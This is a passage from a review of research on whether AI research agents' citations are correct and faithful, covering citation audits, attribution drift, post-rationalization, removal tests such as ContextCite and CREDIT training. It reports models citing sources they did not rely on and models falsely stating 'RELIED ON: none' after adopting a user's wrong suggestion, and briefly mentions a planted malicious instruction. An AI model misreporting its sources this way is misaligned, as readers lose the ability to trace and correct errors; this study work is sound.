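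Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, reached a more favourable view of citing afterwards. They compared eight methods, nearly all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, on four datasets. They measured coverage, the share of the expected citations that appeared, and correctness, which combines precision and recall against the expected citations. These are the results for the most elaborate method of each kind on two of the datasets:

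| Dataset | Citing while writing: coverage / correctness | Citing afterwards: coverage / correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| FEVER (single factual claims) | 27% / 94% | 74% / 75% |

On the other two datasets, correctness was about equal. Human judges found that the cited evidence backed every claim in 78 percent of answers when citations were added afterwards and 69 percent when they were added during writing. Saxena and colleagues conclude that citing afterwards finds more sources, while citing during writing suits cases where each citation must be right.

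The FEVER result needs caution. By the paper's definitions, coverage and recall are nearly the same, and with a recall of 27 percent the correctness score could not exceed 43 percent, so the two figures must have been calculated differently. The tasks also differed, because the methods that cite afterwards received a fixed statement and the others had to write it. Retrieval made a larger difference than timing. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27 to 77 percent.

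Work from 2026 suggests that selecting passages first helps, though Saxena and colleagues did not test it. Wu's writing component, which reduced hallucinations, takes much the same approach. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems in which several agents pass material to one another. Agents that copied passages from a single document lost important context in only 4 to 6 percent of cases. In one system, an agent that summarized all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62 percent of its sentences. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the writing agent the original passages instead of another agent's notes, and separately told it to avoid uncited information, citation recall rose by 5 percent. The gain was modest, so most of the errors must have other causes.

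### How often current citations hold up

The audit *Cited but Not Verified* covers 14 models and 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. A program then split the report into sentences, paired them with their citations and fetched the cited pages. Each pair received yes-or-no scores for whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged relevance and support.

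| Model | Questions with a cited report | Working links | Relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
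| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

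Links worked more than 94 percent of the time for 12 of the 14 models. Among the 11 frontier models, relevance was above 80 percent, but factual support ranged from 39 to 77 percent. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. The three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) often failed to produce a cited report at all, so their scores are based on few reports.

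A second experiment varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, a model could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout. The audit attributes the fall to information overload, in which models mix up facts when they have to combine more sources. For GPT-5.4, though, most of the fall came in two steps, between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. The audit gives no sample sizes for this experiment, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the last step.

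Several choices in the method affect the scores, including how the program assigns citations. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it as well. Suppose a four-sentence paragraph ends with a citation that belongs only to the last sentence. The program tests all four sentences against that source and may record one success and three failures. Liu and colleagues, who count a citation only for the sentence that contains it, would record perfect precision and a recall of 25 percent. If models cite less often per sentence after a long search, this rule could account for part of the fall.

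The program also judges one source at a time. Claim 13 in the bus report would fail against both of its sources, because neither the route length nor the range is enough alone. This lowers the scores of models that combine sources. However, the program is lenient in accepting facts that are "supported or consistent", because a page can be consistent with a claim without establishing it.

The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, less than a thousand words. The audit mentions no such limit for the factual judge. If it had the same limit, claims taken from later in a long document would have failed even when the document supported them.

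People reviewed 50 to 100 of the factual judge's verdicts to calibrate it, but the audit gives no rate of agreement. Other evidence suggests that such judges make many mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight of them on deliberately difficult citations. The best had an F1 score of 0.75 on factual support, and the differences between the eight were not statistically significant. Small gaps in the table of 14 models, such as 54 versus 59 percent, are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

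The number of questions is also uncertain. Several percentages for cited reports, such as 83.3 and 96.7, are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30 or a multiple of 30, so the main comparison may rest on fewer than 130 questions. The gap between relevance and support remains wide despite these problems, but the exact rate of support could be several points higher or lower.

The audit does not cover GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, or any model released later in 2026. Two smaller studies suggest that the problem persists in GPT-5.5. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), agents had to find papers published before 2005 on how a heart protein binds calcium, and extract the measurements. On this narrow and difficult task, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 invented no references in five runs each, but their extracted data were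 only 37 and 40 percent accurate. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested answers to scientific questions when some of the supplied material was unhelpful. GPT-5.5 scored 0.42 out of 1 for faithfulness to the sources it cited, against 0.76 for a system built to correct citations, apparently because GPT-5.5 answered mostly from memory. However, the correction steps themselves brought no statistically significant improvement.

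### Sources that support a claim but go uncited

An audit that looks only at the citations in an answer cannot show whether a better source was available. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, address this with two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the system listed. One table marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Two measures follow:

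citation accuracy = pairs marked in both tables / pairs marked as cited

citation thoroughness = pairs marked in both tables / pairs marked as supporting

Claim 11 cites only the magazine. If the consultant's briefing also mentions that battery buses are quiet, the claim has an accuracy of 1/1 and a thoroughness of 1/2. If a statement has no mark in its row of the support table, no source the system listed supports it. This is worse than a misplaced citation, because the reader cannot find the evidence even by opening every link.

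Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public search engines and research agents. Of these, 168 were about debated issues and 135 came from experts in various fields. Their headline range for citation accuracy, as of August 2025, is 40 to 80 percent, but GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31 percent and You.com's research agent ARI scored 39 percent. GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 79 percent accuracy and 12.5 percent of relevant statements unsupported.

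Listing more sources did not guarantee better support. You.com's other research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left two-thirds of them uncited, and 75 percent of its relevant statements were unsupported. In Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5 percent of relevant statements were unsupported, although 58 percent of citations were accurate. Those two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

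Here, too, a language model judged whether each source supported the claim. Its judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 pairs, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. Because each pair contains only one source, these tables can't represent joint support from several sources either.

### Claims without a citation

Many sentences in a report cite nothing because they build on earlier ones. The bus report might end a section with "So every route is within range of a battery bus". Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks, look for the evidence behind such sentences. A language model identifies the earlier sentences on which sentence s depends, and s inherits their citations:

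V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(s₁) ∪ … ∪ C(sₘ)

C(s) is the set of sources that sentence s cites directly, s₁ to sₘ are the earlier sentences it depends on, and V(s) is the set of sources to check it against. The sentence about every route has no citations, but it depends on claims 2 and 7, so it inherits sources 1, 2, 4 and 5. A checker that reads those sources will find a range for mild weather only and reject the sentence. A checker that compared the sentence only with claims 2 and 7 would have accepted it. *Cited but Not Verified* also extends citations to uncited sentences, but it uses their position on the page, while Han and colleagues use their meaning.

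This method is weaker at finding the right claims to check than at checking them. It extracted about 90 percent of claims, but its F1 score stayed below 70 out of 100 when it sorted them into six types to decide which ones the sources could verify. Given the right claims, the checker reached an F1 of 91.6. Adding a retrieval step reduced the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per thousand claims but lowered F1 to 87.3, presumably because the checker then received less of each source.

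Web search greatly improved the integrity of the models' information. On a ten-point scale, models without search scored between 1 and 2.3, and those with search scored between 5.2 and 7.1. More elaborate research was not always better, as Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.0 with ordinary search and 6.0 as a deep research agent.

A sentence can also lose its citation as material passes from one agent to the next. Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with its input. An agent may write something its input does not support, rely on input that had no citation, omit the citation, or carry over only some of the sources it needs. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, where the agent had evidence for the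 sentence but the reader could not fully trace it. The automatic labels matched human labels for 76 percent of sentences, so these shares are approximate.

### When a source's opinion becomes the answer's own assertion

A source often reports what someone else thinks. If a news article quotes a senator who calls an app dangerous, the article supports "the senator considers the app dangerous", not "the app is dangerous". Hagar and colleagues call the loss of this distinction "attribution drift" and found it in their tests of tools that answer reporters' questions. Sometimes a tool kept a hedge, such as "is seen as", but left out who held the view, so the reader couldn't judge whether to believe that person.

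Claim 12 in the bus report could have the same problem. Suppose the consultant's briefing states that two manufacturers "say they can deliver within a year", and the agent writes that they can. The claim otherwise matches the source, but it omits the fact that matters most to a buyer, which is that the estimate comes from the sellers. A faithful version, "Two manufacturers say they can deliver within a year", is only two words longer.

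The "according to" test catches this error when applied strictly, because the briefing itself does not assert that the buses will arrive on time. People do not always apply it strictly. When someone asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. Menick and colleagues found similar cases, where the evidence was a metaphor, a satire or the plot of a novel, among questions designed to draw out false answers. On these questions, raters judged 59 percent of answers plausible and supported, but only 22 percent truthful and informative.

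Citations reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. NotebookLM, which links its answers to passages in the user's documents, had hallucinations in 13 percent of its answers, compared with 40 percent for ChatGPT and Gemini. But Hagar and colleagues found that attribution drift was not limited to one tool. They recommend that journalists check who made a claim as carefully as they check the claim itself.

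## Whether the model relied on the source it names

A reader who opens a cited page can see whether it supports the claim, but not whether the claim came from it, because the page doesn't show how the model produced the sentence. An answer depends on a source if the model gives that answer with the source present and would not give it with the source removed. Support and dependence usually go together, but if a cited page supports an answer that doesn't depend on it, the correct citation can lead a reader away from an error.

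Suppose instead that the consultant's briefing (source 5) in the bus example misquotes the range test and gives 250 km as a winter figure. The agent takes claim 7 from the briefing and searches for a page to cite only after finishing its draft. It finds the trade magazine (source 4), which has printed the same mistake. The citation is correct, since the magazine does state the claim. But a reader who learns that the figure is wrong will blame the magazine. If the reader blocks the magazine and runs the agent again, claim 7 reappears. The reader also doesn't recheck claims 8 and 12, which come from the briefing too.

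In the original example, the agent relied on the range test but overlooked its mild-weather condition. The test does not support claim 7, so a search for supporting sources finds nothing, even though a reader could see the error by checking the test. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to write that statement. Someone tracing an error needs the contributive source, which here is the range test.

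### Citing a source after the fact

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue that a citation should be both correct and faithful. They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model read this in the document or already knew the answer and looked for a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization, and they regard any method that adds citations to a finished answer as unfaithful by design.

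Post-rationalization seems harmless to a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, if the claim is true and easy to check, such as that Berlin is the capital. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned with law and medicine, where the documents are hard to judge and readers may trust a citation partly because they think the model worked from it. Post-rationalization also matters whenever a claim turns out to be wrong and someone has to find out why.

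To test whether a model cites documents it did not rely on, researchers had Command R+, a model built for cited answers, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into a different document and ran the model again. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when it was a random document, 57 percent when the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when the original answer had already cited it for something else.

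Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control that the original lacked, a run on the same documents without the planted words. Among documents that the answer already cited elsewhere, the model cited 79 to 90 percent somewhere in its new answer when the words were planted and all of them when they were not, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

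The control rate was zero for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, which makes the result easier to interpret. The model moved its citation to the passage with the planted words for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 percent on a set that used other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

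But a model instructed to answer from the passages may simply be following instructions when it cites the doctored passage, which now contains the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the flagged cases by hand. A citation that moves also shows how the model picks its citations, not where it got the answer, so Ledger's name may still have come from the article.

### Taking a source away

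A more direct method is a removal test, which involves deleting one source, having the model answer the same question again, and comparing the answers. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the test requires several answers without the source. In the altered bus example, where the agent found the magazine only after writing, claim 7 still appears when the magazine is removed but disappears when the briefing is removed.

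Removing sources one at a time is slow if there are many of them, and slower still if one wants to know which sentence mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to estimate this from fewer runs:

1. Split the sources into d sentences.
2. Make random versions of the material, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes.
3. For each version v, compute p(v), the probability that the model assigns to the original statement. The model doesn't need to write a new answer.
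4. Fit the formula below, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

log[p(v) / (1 − p(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. A high weight means the statement becomes much less likely without that sentence. In one example, 32 random versions were enough to score 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few of them. If it depends on k of d sentences, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k × log d. The method still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but the same runs can be used for every statement in it.

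Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, as they answered questions and summarized news. Removing the sentences ContextCite scored highest generally lowered the probability that the model would generate the statement at least as much as removing those picked by the other methods tested, such as choosing the sentences closest in meaning to the statement. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the material, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95 percent of the time. Llama-3-8B was also better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the top-scoring material than when it saw all of it.

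ContextCite has trouble with statements that follow from earlier ones. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the method scores the second sentence with the first still in place, so removing the source of the birth date may have no effect. The same would happen with "So every route is within range of a battery bus", because claims 2 and 7 would still be in the answer. Testing whether a conclusion depends on its premises requires removing claims instead of sources.

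### CREDIT: training a model to name what it relied on

Readers of a finished report usually can't rerun the model. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to train models to state in the answer itself what a removal test would have found. Their method, CREDIT, first defines influence. Let s be a piece of information that points to a known answer, such as a user's remark that "I think the answer is X". The model answers once with s present and gives four "counterfactual answers" with s removed.

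| Answer with s present | Counterfactual answers that match s | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Matches s | 0 or 1 of 4 | Influential |
| Matches s | 2 of 4 | Dropped as unclear |
| Matches s | 3 or 4 of 4 | Not influential |
| Does not match s | Any number | Not influential |

By this definition, information is not influential if it only makes the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. The definition does not depend on whether the answer is true.

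Every prompt tells the model to end with a line that starts "RELIED ON:" and names the information its answer depends on, or "none" if it answered from its own knowledge. To build the training data, Zhou and colleagues collected a model's own responses and labelled them with the definition above. They then replaced only that final line. If the suggestion was influential, the new line names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise the line reads "RELIED ON: none". The reasoning and the answer stay as the model wrote them. (Confession training, by contrast, adds a separate report after the answer.)

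They then fine-tuned the model on these edited responses for one pass through the data, with up to two non-influential examples for each influential one. The examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. Qwen3-8B was trained on 27,498 examples, none of which needed human labeling.

The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the model names information that was influential and how often it does not name information that was not influential. A model that always names the information, never names it, or guesses at random scores 0.50.

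Eleven frontier models, which had the instruction but no special training, scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Most of them rarely named the suggestions that had influenced their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named 10 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol named 17 percent. GPT-5 mini named 71 percent, but it also named 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, naming 55 percent of the influential suggestions and 23 percent of the others.

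Training raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86 on a separate test of 105 trivia questions. The fairer comparison is on the 1,708 questions that the frontier models answered, where it rose from 0.53 to 0.79. The other trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81 on those questions, and all of them beat every frontier model at this narrow task.

The gain depended on training the part that users read. Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, which users do not see, and its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name only information that changed its answer, and the model trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. After training on only the "RELIED ON" line, the model mostly stopped writing an answer.

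The score of 0.86 is less impressive next to a trivial rule, which assumes that the model relied on the suggestion whenever its answer matches it. This rule scores 0.76 to 0.89 across the three main models and the different question sets. It does well because a model seldom arrives at the user's wrong answer by itself, but it is useless when the model might have known the answer anyway. A better measure of what CREDIT adds is the score on only the answers that match the suggestion. There, the rule scores 0.50 by construction, while Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.77 with training.

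Across six kinds of information, 339 of 2,121 responses, or about one in six, were still wrong. Annotators examined 50 false attributions and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model credited information it had not needed. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer it had taken from a source as its own knowledge. For example, when asked without help which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, the model answered Bobby Ewing all four times. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it switched to that wrong answer and wrote "RELIED ON: none". A reader who took that line as independent confirmation of the answer would be worse off than a reader who saw no such line.

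### Conflicting sources and unfamiliar kinds of information

The results for Qwen3-8B vary with the kind of information:

| Information in the prompt | Used in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Passage arguing for a false answer | Other passages | 0.66 | 0.77–0.84 |
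| Tag in the question's metadata | No | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Suggestion from a self-declared expert | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Two conflicting pieces | Never in pairs | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The passages that argue for a false answer are the closest to what a research agent reads, because they are free-form text from an existing benchmark rather than a template. Before training, the model named the passage in 98 percent of the cases where the passage influenced its answer, but also in 65 percent of the cases where it didn't. Training reduced the false attributions to between 21 and 38 percent and kept most of the true ones. This is encouraging, although the benchmark contributed only 200 multiple-choice science questions.

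The gains carried over less consistently to kinds of information not used in training. The gain on metadata fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when Zhou and colleagues reworded the template, and scores on notes in the system prompt hardly improved under any wording. Training a model only on user suggestions lowered its score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because it learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

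In the conflict test, each prompt contained two pieces of information, one pointing to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. All three models improved, scoring between 0.75 and 0.79. But when the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it only 8 to 9 percent of the time. The trivial matching rule did better than CREDIT overall, scoring between 0.82 and 0.96. CREDIT was again ahead only on the pieces whose answer the model had given.

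### Sources that repeat one another

A research report differs from these tests. The test questions had short answers, most prompts contained one piece of information, and the experimenters knew in advance which answer each piece favoured. In a report, someone first has to work out what each source implies for each claim. The most serious difference is that a report's sources often agree, and Zhou and colleagues tested only sources that conflict.

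In the original bus example, sources 2, 4 and 5 all give a range of 250 km. If we remove source 2, the agent can still take the figure from the other two, so all four counterfactual answers will probably contain it. Source 2 is then not influential by CREDIT's definition, and the same is true of sources 4 and 5. A model trained on these labels would learn to write "RELIED ON: none" and so present the figure as its own knowledge, although it came entirely from the sources.

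ContextCite handles this case somewhat better, because its random versions sometimes leave out all the copies at once. Suppose the figure appears in the answer whenever at least one copy is present, and its full effect is scored as 1. A source with the only copy would get a weight of 1. With three copies, the figure is always available when source 2 is included. When source 2 is left out, the figure is available three times out of four, because the other two are both missing only a quarter of the time. The weight of source 2 is therefore 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and the other two get the same. Three sources with weights of 1/4 could easily look unimportant in a long list of scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their linear formula to fail when many sources hold the same information.

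*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem within single long documents, where a chart and the text beside it may give the same number. In one benchmark, 19.5 percent of the questions had a needed fact repeated outside the location that annotators had marked as evidence. The share was higher for financial reports, at 14 of 26 questions. An AI model identified these copies, and a human review of 60 questions suggested that it had missed some.

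They then covered the marked location and had four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, answer again. When the input contained a copy of the evidence, 76 to 94 percent of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every known copy as well, 20 to 53 percent did. So for 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers, covering only the marked location made the evidence seem not to matter when it did. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because they had copies, so they show how badly the test fails when copies exist, but not how often that happens. A pool of web pages may well contain more copies than a single document, since sites reprint one another.

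One fix is to find the copies first and remove them together. Without sources 2, 4 and 5, the agent has no range to report, so the group counts as influential. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model extract the fact, look for other passages that might state it, and verify each one. Removing everything the model found closed 78 percent of the gap between covering one location and covering all of them. Across whole documents, though, the detector found only 55 percent of the pages with copies. Trying every combination of sources instead would be impractical. With 100 sources, testing the 4,950 pairs alone would take 19,800 runs at four counterfactual answers per pair.

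Removing the whole group shows that the answer depended on the fact, but not which copy the model used. This hardly matters for the bus report, because the reader most needs to know that the magazine and the briefing copied the manufacturer's test. Experiments on the model can't uncover that, because it is a fact about the sources.

Research agents make removal harder still. If a page is missing, the agent may search differently and find a replacement, so the new report can differ from the old one for many reasons. The agent that writes the report may also see only another agent's notes. Hirsch and colleagues trace sources without rerunning the agents. For each sentence in the report, they find all the passages in the writing agent's input that support it, then trace those passages back through the earlier agents. Their choice of passages agreed with human annotators for 75 percent of the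 relevant sentences. This method does list copies, because it collects redundant passages too. But it only finds text that could have produced the sentence. If the model wrote from memory and happened to match its notes, the method would still attribute the sentence to the notes.

### Answers computed from recorded evidence

Another approach is to build a system that can answer only from evidence it has recorded. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) describes one that estimates what outsiders can infer about an organisation from public documents. A small neural network marks facts in the text but writes nothing. Each fact becomes a row with a value, a date, an exact quotation, and a status such as "asserted", "planned" or "denied". Fixed rules and statistical procedures then compute each answer from the rows, and the system lists the rows it used. Anyone can replay the computation. Because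 the answer is computed from the cited rows, the citation shows evidence the system relied on.

Al Ameen tested the system on 128 questions about each of 16 invented firms. Its certified answers were correct in 93 percent of the cases that the scoring program could resolve, compared with 49 to 73 percent for answers that language models backed with quotations. The comparison favours the system somewhat, because it can abstain and Al Ameen developed it using the same 16 firms. In a further test that included articles in ordinary prose, the evidence established 70 percent of the system's evidence-backed answers, compared with 18 to 56 percent for the language models. The system's other evidence-backed answers also certainly came from their evidence, but that evidence was not enough to establish them.

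The system also groups republished copies of an announcement and counts them as one source, which is what the bus report needed. Its main limitation is that it only answers a fixed list of questions with short answers, such as a date, a name or a number, and someone has to write the rules for each subject. A research agent could hardly produce a whole report this way, but it might produce the figures.

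For the bus report, the row from the range test would contain "250 km", "mild weather" and the manufacturer's sentence. A rule that requires a winter range would find no matching row and give no answer. If the extraction step had dropped "mild weather", the rule would wrongly accept the figure, and every replay would repeat the error. But a reader could trace the answer to that row and see "mild weather" in the quoted sentence.

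## Which claims the conclusion depends on

A councillor with fifteen minutes and a list of 12 claims, each with its sources, still has to decide which claim to check first. A claim can be important in two ways, so starting with the most important claims could mean two different orders.

A claim is central if it answers the user's question. It is load-bearing if the conclusion would change were the claim false. If someone asks how many planets orbit the sun, "eight" is both. In the bus report, a claim can be one without being the other. The city asked whether to replace its diesel buses, and claims 10 and 11, on exhaust and noise, bear directly on that question. Yet the recommendation would stay the same if battery buses were as loud as diesel ones. Claim 9, that the depot has room and power for the chargers, is load-bearing even though it looks like a detail, because the city can't run the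 buses if it is false.

A reader can judge whether a claim is central by comparing it with the question. Judging whether it is load-bearing requires understanding the whole argument, because the reader has to suppose the claim is false and work out whether the conclusion still follows. Most existing measures use centrality, which is easier to automate.

### Weighting claims by the question

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much factual precision falls when the key fact in an answer is wrong. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions from six datasets, each in a paragraph. GPT-4o then made two copies of each answer with as few changes as possible, one that left out the most important information and one that made it false. For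 a question about which tribe Geronimo led, the false copy replaced "Apache" with "Sioux" at the start but still mentioned the Chiricahua Apache later in the same sentence.

Their own measures, called VITAL, add a step in which a language model ranks the claims by their importance to the question, ignoring whether they are true, and labels each one vital, okay or less important. One measure is precision on the vital claims alone. Another flags the whole answer if any vital claim lacks support.

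| Measure | Questions | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | Single-answer | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Factual precision | Open-ended | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Precision on vital claims | Single-answer | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Precision on vital claims | Open-ended | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Answers flagged | Single-answer | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
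| Answers flagged | Open-ended | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |

A wrong key fact lowered ordinary precision by only 5 to 6 points. This is about what the formula implies, since answers to single-answer questions contained 22 claims on average, and one false claim in 22 lowers precision by 4.5 points. In the false copies, precision started at about 60 percent and rose as later, mostly true claims diluted the error.

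The flag reacts much more strongly, but it also appeared on 45 percent of the unaltered answers. Some of those may have contained real errors. If none did, and one answer in ten had a wrong key fact, only about 18 percent of flagged single-answer responses would have a wrong key fact.

The measures work less well on open-ended questions, which are closer to what people ask research agents. The model labelled 11 of 29 claims vital in those answers, compared with 4 of 22 for single-answer questions. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace. GPT-4o wrote, altered, ranked and checked the answers. Wanner and colleagues see no reason to expect different results from another model, but they did not test one.

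Other researchers give each fact a weight. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the Pyramid Method, a way of grading summaries in which a fact counts for more if more of the reference texts contain it. The weighted scores had a correlation of 0.701 with human judgments. That figure appears to be based on only the nine models compared, since the reported p-value of 0.036 matches nine data points, so the true correlation could be a good deal higher or lower.

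How often a claim appears in reference answers is a poor guide to whether the conclusion depends on it. If ten consultants wrote reference answers for the city, nearly all would probably mention that battery buses are quiet, but few would give the length of the city's longest route.

### The recommendation as a graph

A dependency graph shows which claims the conclusion needs and how they combine. Take one part of the bus recommendation, that battery buses can serve the longest route in winter, and treat the length of that route as certain. Suppose the report also offers a fallback in case the range falls short, which is to recharge at the terminus at midday. The conclusion then depends on three claims:

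- A: the depot has room and power for the chargers (claim 9).
- B: a battery bus runs 250 km on one charge in winter (claim 7).
- C: a bus can recharge at the terminus at midday.

The conclusion needs A and (B or C). Suppose that before checking anything, a reader gives A a probability of 0.9 and B and C a probability of 0.8 each, and takes the three to be independent. At least one of B and C is true with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, so:

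P(conclusion) = 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864

To see how much the conclusion depends on each claim, set that claim to true, then to false, and compare the results.

| Claim | Conclusion if the claim is true | Conclusion if it is false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.18 |

The conclusion is false with probability 0.136, and A accounts for 0.1 of that, so checking A alone catches 74 percent of the cases in which the conclusion fails. A reader who checked the least certain claims first would instead start with B or C, each of which is twice as likely to be false as A. Checking B alone can't establish whether the conclusion is true, because the conclusion still has a probability of 0.72 if B is false. Multiplying the chance that each claim is false by how much its being false would lower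 the conclusion's probability ranks the claims, with 0.096 for A and 0.036 each for B and C.

The ranking changes as the reader learns more. Once the reader finds that B is false, as it is in the bus report, the conclusion depends on A and C together, and the difference for C rises from 0.18 to 0.9. A list in a fixed order would leave C near the bottom.

This assumes that B and C can fail separately. If the agent calculated both the winter range and the midday charging time from the manufacturer's figure for energy use, one wrong figure could falsify both. In the extreme case where they always fail together, the conclusion's probability drops to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The shared figure then has a difference of 0.9 and matters more than A, whose difference falls to 0.8. The report may never state that figure as a claim.

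### Getting the graph out of a report

*CompareDR* has a model work out these links from a research report's prose by listing the claims and the relations between them. Each relation has one or more premises, a conclusion, a type (support, qualification, rebuttal or synthesis), a note on how the premises bear on the conclusion and, where applicable, a label of necessary or contributory. Because several premises can support a conclusion jointly, the model could record the bus argument as two relations, one from A and B and one from A and C. A appears in both, so a reader can see that the conclusion needs it. The model is instructed to record the argument as the report presents it, so the relations don't show whether the argument is sound.

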